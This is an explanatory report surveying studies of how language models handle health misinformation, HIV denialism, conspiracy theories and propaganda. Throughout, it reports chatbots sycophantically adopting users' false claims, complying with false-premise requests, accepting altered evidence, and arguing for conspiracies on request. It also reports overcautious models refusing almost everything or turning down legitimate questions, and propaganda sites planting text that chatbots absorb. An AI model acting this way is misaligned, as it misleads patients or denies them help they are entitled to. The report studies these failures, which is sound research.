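If labels in the text don't work, a developer could try to add the label during training instead. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) does this by altering the gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would make a document easier to predict. A small network called a Goggles module adjusts these changes so that the model learns both what the document describes and that it is fictional.

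Penman trained the module using a copy of the model whose prompt stated that the documents were fictional. The module was adjusted until models finetuned through it answered like this copy without the prompt. Training took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, after which the module could be used on new documents.

Penman tested it on two of Mayne and colleagues' claims and on two sets of invented subjects. The table gives the share of answers that treated the false content as false.

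| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, without warnings | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The experiment in the second row reproduced Negation Neglect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Goggles largely overcame it without reducing scores on two general benchmarks. In-context distillation, which trains the model on the prompted copy's answers while it learns the documents, did at least as well on the two claims where Penman tried it. But it requires developers to write new questions and collect new answers for every subject, whereas they can reuse a Goggles module.

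Penman tested only this one model, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The module also stopped working when the model learned the documents at a lower learning rate (smaller weight changes at each step) than the one used to train the module. It is therefore unclear whether the module would work in pretraining.

A more basic obstacle for vaccines and HIV is that developers must already know which documents are false to choose which ones pass through the module. Rebuttals combine a false claim with a true explanation of why it is wrong, so marking the whole page as fictional could train the model to treat the explanation as false too.

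### Which rebuttals are likely to help

Rebuttals could greatly change the balance of training text about vaccines if models learn the myth from them. In Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents support the claim that vaccines cause autism and about 102,000 don't. If all documents had equal influence and 28,000 of the second group (27%) taught the myth instead of the correction, the two sides would be equal at 74,000 each. Chatbots reject this myth very reliably, so either few rebuttals teach it or something else, such as post-training, compensates.

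The wording of real rebuttals probably limits the damage. "Vaccines do not cause autism" denies the claim within the sentence, which is the form of denial that models learned best. A page that sets out a myth and then the facts resembles the pairs used in immunisation, although in pretraining the model also has to predict the myth. The riskiest pages retell an activist's story at length and put the verdict in a separate box.

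The central claim of HIV denialism is itself a denial, which creates a problem when a text quotes the claim and labels it false. Science Feedback, for example, prints "HIV does not cause AIDS" beside the verdict "Incorrect". If a model ignored the verdict, it would be left with a complete denialist sentence, in the form that Mayne and colleagues found models learn well. A rebuttal that states that HIV causes AIDS avoids this problem, and medical texts constantly make that statement without mentioning denialism.

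## False claims in the prompt and on retrieved pages

A chatbot that rejects a false claim when asked about it plainly may still accept the claim when a user insists on it, builds it into a question or pastes in a document that contains it. It may also accept a false claim that it finds through web search. Mild insistence often doesn't change a chatbot's answer, since the chatbots that Reis and colleagues tested refuted vaccine myths even when the user claimed to be sure of them. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 found failure rates from zero to 100%, depending on the model and on how the false claim reached it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns medicine in general, and none of it gives a rate for HIV denialism.

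### Hospital notes, Reddit posts and bad arguments

Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used three kinds of text, according to *Can Medical AI Lie*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that led the study. The first was real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The other two were common health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote.

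In a neutral prompt, the researchers asked each model whether the text contained incorrect medical information. In ten other versions, they backed the false claim with a bad argument. In one example, which Science-Based Medicine quotes, they told the model that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the recommendation.

Mount Sinai says the study tested nine models with more than a million prompts, while Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The larger figures are probably right, because they also appear in *Large language models and misinformation*, a text from *The Lancet* republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

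| What the model saw | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All texts, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Hospital discharge summaries, neutral prompt | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts, neutral prompt | 8.9% |
| All texts, endorsed by a senior clinician | 35% |
| All texts, with a warning that ignoring the advice could be serious | 34% |
| All texts, with the argument that many people support the claim | about 12% |

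Most of the bad arguments made the models less likely to accept false claims. Writers who spread misinformation often appeal to what "everyone knows", so a model may have learned to associate such phrases with false claims. Only appealing to a senior clinician and warning of serious consequences raised acceptance, neither by more than three percentage points.

The gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts was much larger, at 37 points. Klang concludes that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does. The comparison can't fully support this, because the two sources contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated common myths, which people have often rebutted in writing, while the researchers made up the recommendations in the notes. Cold milk also sounds more reasonable than many internet myths, and it appeared among a real patient's genuine instructions.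 To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to write the same claim as a discharge note and as a Reddit post.

The claim that vaccines cause autism is closer to the Reddit myths. A made-up warning in a doctor's letter, for example that a child's asthma inhaler makes a routine vaccine dangerous, is closer to the altered notes. A model would probably accept such a warning more often than the autism claim.

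GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims and the weakest model accepted 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. The acceptance rate covers only false claims, so a model that objected to every recommendation would get a perfect score. The models also wrongly reported a logical fallacy in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which shows that some of their caution was indiscriminate.

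### Users who push back

Omar and colleagues had models judge text that someone else had written. In an ordinary conversation, the false claim often comes from the user, and a model may give in to avoid disagreeing. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* raises this problem about its own results. It used neutral questions, but hesitant people often state what they already believe, so ChatGPT's moderate scores for correcting misinformation may be higher than they would be with real users.

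*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026) measured sycophancy in five open models using 500 medical questions. For each question, a model wrote a plausible false claim and a physician checked it. In half of the 1.2 million trials, the user included the claim in the first question. In the rest, the user raised it after the model had answered, and the researchers kept only the trials in which that first answer was correct.

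The models gave in to the false claim 2.53% of the time when it was in the first question and 6.99% of the time when it was used to challenge a correct answer. An earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite order, so the effect of timing may depend on the models or the prompts. Rates also differed widely between models. When challenged, GPT-OSS-120B gave in 0.41% of the time, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers gave in 14.12% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with those of human raters.

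After a correct first answer, models gave in to 9.01% of challenges from users who claimed to be physicians and 5.05% of those from laypeople. Once Ping and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician. This agrees with Omar and colleagues' result for the senior clinician. A chatbot might therefore be more likely to give in to an opponent of vaccination who claims to be a doctor than to a worried parent.

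Citing several invented sources raised sycophancy from 1.99% to 3.08% when the user did so in the first question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user was disputing an answer the model had already given. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the fake evidence more closely once they had an answer to compare it with. However, one model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave in more often when the user disputed its answer with a single fake source.

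Sycophancy varied even more between questions than between models. On a question where models were prone to give in, the odds of it after a correct answer were about 16 times those on an average question. Suppose, for illustration, that models give in 2% of the time on an average question. Multiplying the odds by 16 gives

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 16 \approx 0.33$$

which is a probability of about 25%. An average over many medical questions therefore reveals little about any one claim. The autism myth may be among the easiest claims to resist because it is so well known, and a claim about the passenger virus may be much harder, but researchers would have to test each separately.

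### When disagreement alone is enough

A user may not need to argue for a particular falsehood. In *The Patient Is Always Right*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and asked for the most likely diagnosis. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns that they had a different condition, without reporting any new symptoms. Some patients cited websites or other chatbots, and others said doctors had long dismissed their rare disease.

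On average, the models switched to the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and to some other diagnosis in a further 19.5%. A patient who only expressed mild doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named a condition, so the models seem to have treated disagreement itself as evidence against their diagnosis.

Changing an answer when challenged can be reasonable if the diagnosis is difficult. Many of the cases came from a set on which OpenAI's o3 model named the correct diagnosis only 51.1% of the time, and a model that is often wrong has some reason to reconsider. It has no such reason when a parent suggests that vaccines might cause autism, because the evidence against a link is much stronger. The average of 23.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots would abandon a correct answer about vaccines.

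The results for invented diseases are more useful because no evidence could support such a diagnosis. When the patient insisted on a made-up condition, Gemma-3-27B adopted it in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The last two are used in the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so many users already have a chatbot that resists a baseless claim over several turns. But those two models adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 15.7% and 10.7% of conversations, respectively. Plausible falsehoods were also the hardest to correct in the experiments on planted documents.

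Four of the seven open models adopted the invented disease more often than a real but unrelated one. This may be because a model has learned the real disease's symptoms, which don't match the patient's, but has learned nothing that contradicts the invented one. If so, a newly invented vaccine injury could be harder to resist than a famous myth.

Medical training helped in this experiment. MedGemma-27B, which Google built from Gemma with further medical training, adopted the invented disease 26.2% of the time, about half as often as Gemma-3-27B. In Omar and colleagues' study, however, medically trained models did worse than general ones. The Gemma comparison better isolates the effect of medical training because both models share a base, but it covers only one pair.

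### Questions that assume the claim is true

People who believe a myth often ask about what follows from it without stating the myth itself. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models respond to such questions, using drugs that are sold under two names. It asked them to explain, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. In earlier tests, all five had matched such names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote the false explanation for all 50 pairs of names, and Llama3-8B did so for 47.

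These models wrote falsehoods that they could have recognised, so what a model writes on request doesn't reliably show how it would answer if asked whether the claim is true. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) likewise found that several widely used chatbots could be instructed to produce health disinformation (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*).

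Patients' questions are usually longer, and their false assumptions are harder to spot. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) created 585 questions with such assumptions. In one, a user asks whether a relative with liver cancer should get the hepatitis B vaccine to help him recover, but the vaccine prevents infection and doesn't treat cancer. Of the models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting 27.2% of the assumptions, while GPT-4o fully corrected 5.8%.

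These scores overstate the problem because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already failed. They went through 994 myths three times, aiming to write three questions per myth each time, or about 8,900 in total. Only 1,692 questions, roughly a fifth of that number, passed this stage, and physicians then reviewed a selection of them. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

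Newer models address more of the false assumptions in users' questions but often still answer as if those assumptions were true. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra et al., 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering directly, and tested five models on 100 of them. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers but still supplied what the patient had asked for in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

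An answer can correct a user's mistaken plan and still help carry it out. In one example, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs urgent medical care because diabetic feet can quickly become infected. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it safely. In three of ten GPT-5 answers that physicians reviewed, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

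Someone might ask a chatbot how to come off AZT "since it causes AIDS". The chatbot might correctly explain that HIV causes AIDS but still give a schedule for stopping the medicine. A test that checked only whether the chatbot rejected the myth would pass this answer, but a patient who followed the schedule could be badly harmed.

### Attempts to fix the problem

Sambara and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the models to look for false assumptions before answering, gave them medical texts retrieved for each question, or supplied a list of the false assumptions that a doctor had corrected.

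| Model | Remedy | Addressed a false assumption | Still went along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Look for false assumptions | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Retrieved medical texts | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | List of false assumptions | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 78% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Look for false assumptions | 84% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Retrieved medical texts | 69% | 49% |
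| Claude Opus 4.5 | List of false assumptions | 99% | 33% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The list worked best, but a chatbot wouldn't have it in real use. Even with the list, Claude Opus 4.5 went along with a third of the false assumptions and GPT-5 with well over half. Knowing that an assumption is false therefore isn't enough, because the model must also decline to answer the question as asked. Post-training may discourage this if raters prefer direct answers.

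Prompts worked better on the requests about drug names. When Chen, Gao and colleagues told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected 94% of the false requests and explained why. A developer could add both hints to every conversation. But unlike the long questions from Reddit, these requests contained one simple error that the models could already detect.

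Further training had a larger effect, but the models then refused some legitimate requests. After training on 300 examples of refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before. It complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and a similarly trained Llama3-8B complied with 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance, but a chatbot that turned down a quarter of reasonable questions would frustrate patients and might send them to worse sources.

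In a commentary on Omar and colleagues' study, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose a different kind of training. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes how a developer would train a model on false health claims while a prompt instructed it to produce misinformation. Without that prompt, the model should then be more likely to answer truthfully. Slocum and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since their model stopped asserting false facts once they removed an instruction to pretend. But the commentary does not test the proposal, and a developer who applied the method badly could teach the model the false claims instead.

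### Retrieval and false pages

Retrieval adds the text of web pages to a model's prompt. Developers use it so that the model can rely on pages newer than its training text, for example when vaccine schedules change, but this reliance also makes false pages dangerous.

Models sometimes side with a user's false claim even when they have been given the right answer. Ping and colleagues imitated perfect retrieval by putting the verified answer in the models' instructions. This reduced sycophancy from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim was in the first question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user challenged a correct answer.

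Language models can accept false evidence when it is included in a prompt. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mo and colleagues (2026), who altered evidence from clinical trials before giving it to models. They replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, a treatment for a different condition, a non-medical object or a toxic substance. The models accepted all four kinds of replacement and summarised the evidence as given. Up to 80% of the answers about a toxic substance gave no sign that anything was wrong, although the models should have known that it was toxic.

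This suggests that the form of a page matters a lot. An anonymous post claiming that HIV is harmless resembles the Reddit myths that models mostly rejected, while a denialist paper with an abstract, methods and references looks much more like the altered trial evidence. If a user asked about Duesberg's theory and the search returned his paper from PubMed Central, the chatbot might summarise its argument accurately without adding that later research had refuted it.

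Search doesn't reliably put the better source first, either. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, warn that a system can draw on many sources without prioritising sound medical evidence, and that models may fail to recognise unreliable sources. They base this on earlier research and did not test false pages themselves. The risk is probably greatest for rare queries. A search for "vaccines autism" returns many corrections, but someone who searches for an unusual denialist phrase may find only pages by people who use it.

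A retrieved page may also be the work of another language model. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, consists largely of articles that the company's Grok model generated. If a chatbot answered a question about HIV from such an article, its agreement with the article would be weak evidence that either was right, because both models may have learned from the same web text. Because the article looks like an encyclopedia entry, a user might mistake the citation for an independent check by a human editor.

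### When an official source adopts a refuted claim

Preferring official sources is the most obvious protection against false pages, and most of the models in *Whose Facts Win?* already preferred them. The rule is usually sensible, but a chatbot that follows it would now rely on the CDC's rewritten page on autism.

The problem is worse because the page is new. When an updated official page disagrees with a model's training text about a vaccine schedule, the updated page is normally right, but on the autism question the older text is right. A chatbot without web access could therefore give a better answer than one that looks up the latest guidance, at least until developers train new models on text that includes the rewritten page.

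How far a page should change an answer depends on how much evidence it adds. Suppose a model's training text has left it with odds of 1 to 99 that vaccines cause autism, and that it treats a statement from a trusted agency as multiplying those odds by 5. The probability rises only to

$$\frac{5}{5 + 99} \approx 4.8\%$$

and the chatbot should still reject the claim. Now suppose the search also returns two news sites that repeat the agency's statement. If the model treats all three pages as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 5 three times, and the probability becomes

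$$\frac{125}{125 + 99} \approx 55.8\%$$

The two news sites only repeated one agency's opinion, so the right figure is still 4.8%. Many pages copy official statements, so a system that judges a claim by how many search results support it can easily mistake the copies for independent evidence.

Even a factor of 5 is too high here. A trusted agency's statement is good evidence when the agency would be unlikely to make it if it were false, as when a large new study has changed its view. The CDC relied on old reviews and an argument it could have made before the change. Kennedy's appointment as health secretary earlier in 2025 could plausibly explain the new wording without new evidence, so the change should barely affect a well-informed reader's view of vaccines.

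A chatbot could still report the change accurately by describing the new wording when a user asks for the CDC's position. If the user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should answer from the research, such as the large Danish study, and mention the CDC's position only to explain why it is wrong. Presenting the agency and the researchers as equal sides would be false balance.

Some users will combine the two questions, for instance by asking which vaccines to skip now that the CDC no longer rules out a link with autism. The part about the CDC is true, so a chatbot that checks only that part will find nothing to correct. It also has to detect that the user has drawn a conclusion about vaccines from a change in an agency's wording. Sambara and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots might explain this and still list vaccines to skip.

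Many tests of chatbots, including those by Deiana and colleagues and by Reis and colleagues, also judge answers against official sources. A researcher who used the CDC's current page as the answer key would mark a correct answer about autism as wrong. Tests of resistance therefore need answer keys based on the underlying studies, or at least on positions that several agencies reached independently.

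To measure how the CDC's change affected chatbots, researchers would ideally compare answers to the same questions from before and after 19 November 2025. They would need answers saved at the time, because only the company that runs a chatbot can see its users' conversations, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. They would also have to separate the effect of the page from the effect of any model update.

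A controlled experiment avoids both difficulties. Researchers could give one model the old CDC page, the new one or no page, then ask it whether vaccines cause autism. They could also attribute the new text to an unknown blog. If the model accepted the argument only under the CDC's name, it would be deferring to the agency. If it accepted it under either name, the wording itself would be misleading the model, and a list of trusted websites would offer little protection.

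The same experiment would work for HIV, which governments have been wrong about before. A chatbot that always ranked a national government above other sources would have repeated President Mbeki's claim about AZT to South African patients.

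## Other subjects and other languages

Chatbots handle questions about vaccines better than questions about diet or exercise, and they reject theories about 9/11 more firmly than theories about the assassination of President Kennedy. These differences could help explain why chatbots resist anti-vaccine claims, because subjects vary in how much experts agree, how much accurate text exists and how closely developers monitor them. Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and none appears to have covered HIV denialism.

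### Five health subjects

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI 50 prompts each. Ten prompts were about vaccines, and ten each were about cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject graded the 250 answers and judged 49.6% of them problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). The study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026.

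BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a "problematic" answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts scored answers for accuracy and completeness, and also looked for false balance. An answer could therefore refute the myth that vaccines cause autism and still be rated problematic for leaving out something a parent needed to know.

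The study compares subjects by z-scores, which measure how far a count lies from what an even spread of bad answers would produce. The standard formula is

$$z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E(1-g)(1-s)}}$$

where $O$ is the observed count, $E$ is the expected count, $g$ is the group's share of all answers and $s$ is the share of all answers with that grade. The five chatbots gave 49 highly problematic answers in total, so an even spread would give each of them 9.8. Grok's published score of +2.07 corresponds to 15:

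$$\frac{15 - 9.8}{\sqrt{9.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.804}} \approx 2.07$$

A single score above about 2 or below about -2 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. BMJ Group announced that Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers (58%), but this is probably its total for both grades of problematic answer. Carsten Eickhoff, a data scientist, wrote on ScienceAlert that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic overall.

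The average score was −2.57 for vaccines and −2.12 for cancer, so chatbots gave fewer problematic answers on these subjects than they would have if such answers were spread evenly across subjects. Stem cells scored +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. According to Eickhoff, roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, which implies about two-thirds for the other three subjects combined.

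Eickhoff attributes the ranking to the evidence available on each subject. Vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research, while the web is full of conflicting advice about nutrition and exercise. That is plausible, but ten prompts are a small sample of a subject, and the nutrition prompts may have been harder. One badly chosen prompt could also produce problematic answers from all five chatbots, adding five to the count.

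The overall error rate is high partly because Tiller and colleagues wrote prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often ordinary users would encounter them. Chatbots gave highly problematic answers to 32% of open-ended prompts, which usually asked for a list, and to 7% of closed ones, which usually had one correct answer. A list gives a chatbot several chances to include something harmful. CIDRAP reports only two refusals to answer, both from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and non-traditional cancer therapies.

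Plain questions about cancer produced much better results, even with an older model. In 2023, reviewers took questions from a US National Cancer Institute page on cancer myths and compared ChatGPT's answers with the institute's. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* reports an accuracy of 96.9% for ChatGPT. The wording of a question may therefore matter as much as its subject.

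The chatbots in the audit are also old now, and Tiller and colleagues used the free versions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Reviewers found 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. These figures can't measure progress since the audit because the subject, questions and grading were different.

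### Conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories between October and December 2024. Five had circulated for at least 15 years, including the theories that the US government was behind 9/11 and that it sprays harmful chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails"). The other four concerned recent news, including the claim that Democrats created and controlled Hurricane Milton, which had just struck Florida. The researchers posed as casually curious users and asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory, some neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and some leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

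The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of answers to neutral questions and 78% of answers to leading ones, so they were slightly more likely to correct a user who seemed to believe it. The researchers didn't test what happened when the user argued back.

The Kennedy assassination was the clear exception. All the chatbots described the conspiracy theories at length and were largely non-committal, often presenting a false balance between the official account and its rivals. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute this partly to questions about the killing that remain open after 60 years. People have written an enormous amount about Kennedy's death, including official reports, so a large volume of text on a subject doesn't guarantee that models will resist conspiracy theories about it.

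The recent theories are more informative, because few models could have learned about them in training. Chatbots rejected the Hurricane Milton claim about as firmly as the old theories, but did much less to counter the claims that Donald Trump staged an attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election. One likely reason is that models can reject the Milton claim just by knowing that nobody can steer a hurricane. Science doesn't rule out a staged shooting, so a chatbot has to know what happened to reject that claim.

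FitzGerald and colleagues instead favour the explanation that companies choose particular subjects to protect. They note that antisemitic questions drew especially strong disapproval, and that Gemini answered 36 questions, mostly political, with a stock refusal. But they inferred the companies' rules from the chatbots' answers, and a model could also have learned from ordinary text that people condemn antisemitism.

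Grok provides better evidence that developers' choices matter. Its "Fun Mode" treated conspiracy theories as jokes, played down concerns about them and recommended websites that promote them, while its normal mode more often countered them with facts. If both modes ran on the same model, as their names suggest, their training text about 9/11 was the same, so the developer's instructions must explain most of the difference.

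Newer models also differ in whether they will argue for a conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that researchers had told to argue for or against it. Several leading models raised belief substantially when told to argue for the theory, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theory. The study tested what models write on request rather than how they answer plain questions.

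### Climate and politics

There is little direct evidence on whether language models resist climate denial. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kuznetsova and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT was surprisingly good at recognising conspiratorial claims in English about several subjects, including climate change. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes tests of how well models classify climate texts, verify climate statements and communicate uncertainty. A chatbot could do well on all of these tests and still give in to a user who insists that the planet is cooling.

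At least one developer treats climate denial and anti-vaccine claims as the same kind of problem. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open model, names conspiracy theories about vaccines and climate change as examples of dangerous misinformation that a chatbot should correct. It counts an answer that falls back on "mixed opinions" as a failure. Chatbots probably resist climate denial well, given the strong scientific consensus, but there is no good recent figure to compare with those for vaccines.

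Models do much worse on political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had already judged. Standard models performed poorly. Reasoning before answering barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online.

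The models did far better when the researchers gave them PolitiFact's summaries. Their macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common verdicts equally, rose by 233% on average. A model that improved by that much must have started below about 0.30, since the score can't exceed 1. PolitiFact's verdicts were also the answer key, so the gain mostly shows that models can use a rebuttal when given the right one.

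A published rebuttal therefore isn't enough by itself for a model to resist a false claim. Fact-checkers may write only a page or two about a politician's claim, and the model has to recall or retrieve that page. Vaccine myths have thousands of rebuttals, and the underlying facts also appear in medical texts that don't mention the myths.

### Propaganda and data voids

State propaganda is a test of how language models handle subjects with little reliable text. Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that they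 repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Some researchers concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by planting text for them to absorb.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers write in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* that most of those references served to debunk the claims. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

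Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. On this account, a chatbot cites a propaganda site because it can't find much else. A user would see false claims only when asking in specific terms about an obscure subject that credible outlets had ignored.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard used claims that the network was known to spread, while Alyukov and colleagues used a small set of their own, which included some of NewsGuard's. One of these, about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, drew no references to Pravda sites, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

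The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until chatbots pick them up, and separately describes deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov and colleagues mostly measured the use of sources in answers. Propaganda could also change a model through training, as misleading posts did in the bushfire experiment, and a low rate of citations wouldn't rule that out.

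A chatbot that resists old conspiracy theories may still repeat false news. In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, Perplexity was the most consistent chatbot at countering conspiracy theories with facts and pointing to good sources. But *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perplexity spread false claims on 46.67% of news topics in a later NewsGuard test, compared with 10% for Claude. The chatbots had changed between the two tests, so the change of subject may not explain the whole difference.

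### Health claims in 21 languages

If resistance depends on how much reliable text a model has read, it should be weaker in languages with less text on the web. VaxEval found little difference between English, Spanish and Chinese on matched questions, but all three are widely used. Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models in 21 languages in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*. They took 1,975 claims about food and health that UK or EU regulators had authorised, translated them with GPT-4o-mini and asked the models whether the evidence supported each one.

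Average accuracy (95% confidence interval) was 96.2–97.3% in English, 97.3–98.2% in Portuguese, 91.2–92.9% in Korean and 87.8–89.8% in Persian. It fell as grammatical similarity to English decreased. Translation errors could explain some of the decline, although Garg and Fetzer translated the claims back into English and found that their meaning had mostly survived.

All of these claims were true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means that models rejected more true claims in that language, but it doesn't show whether they would accept false ones. They might even reject more myths in Persian if they were more likely to reject claims of any kind in that language.

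Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 true and false public health claims in English that journalists had checked. Error rates ranged from about 28% for the best models to 44% for Phi-4. In the full collection, about 63% of the claims labelled either true or false are true. If the sample had a similar mix, answering "true" every time would have produced an error rate of about 37%, lower than Phi-4's.

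The models were most accurate on Covid and least accurate on general health. They also did better on text from Fox News and the CDC than on abstracts from *Nature*'s website. Garg and Fetzer suggest that news sites supply more of the training text, that journalists write shorter and clearer claims, and that developers paid special attention to Covid myths. They had no direct evidence that developers did this, and the vast amount of text about Covid and the many organised rebuttals could also explain the models' accuracy on it. The gaps between subjects and sources in English were at least as large as the gaps between languages.

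### Detecting misinformation in Bangla

Farid and colleagues studied Bangla, which has far less labelled text about health misinformation than English. They used software to translate the English transcripts of 286 videos, mainly about mental health, and had two native speakers check the translations. They then tested small open models on extracting health claims from the transcripts and identifying the misinformation. The table gives the models' F1 scores out of 100, counting all claims together.

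| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 23.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7 | 14.9 |

Three models did worse in Bangla than in English, one did about the same, and Phi-4 did much better. The results don't support a general rule that models detect less misinformation in languages with less training text. Farid and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 and Qwen had better multilingual training, but this wouldn't explain why Phi-4 scored higher in Bangla than in English.

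Even the better models missed many claims. In Bangla, 80.9% of what Phi-4 extracted was correct, but it found only 52.7% of what the human expert had marked. The score combines finding claims with judging them, so a model may score low because it overlooked claims, not because it believed them. The sample prompt for extracting claims also told the model to respond only in English, so the study can't show how a chatbot would answer a parent in Bangla.

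When a misinformation detector is trained in one language and used in another, shared subject matter may help more than similar grammar. Farid and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which such detectors worked well between Arabic and Chinese, where both sets of text focused on Covid, but poorly between English and Polish, where the subjects differed. This suggests that a language model could apply what it learned about vaccines in English to questions in another language, but might miss a myth that circulates only locally.

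Neither study asked chatbots about anti-vaccine claims or HIV denialism. Russian would be a good language for testing chatbots on HIV denialism, since a large denialist community has written in it for years.

### What the resistant subjects have in common

The table compares subjects on four conditions that might produce resistance. Most entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured all four conditions across subjects.

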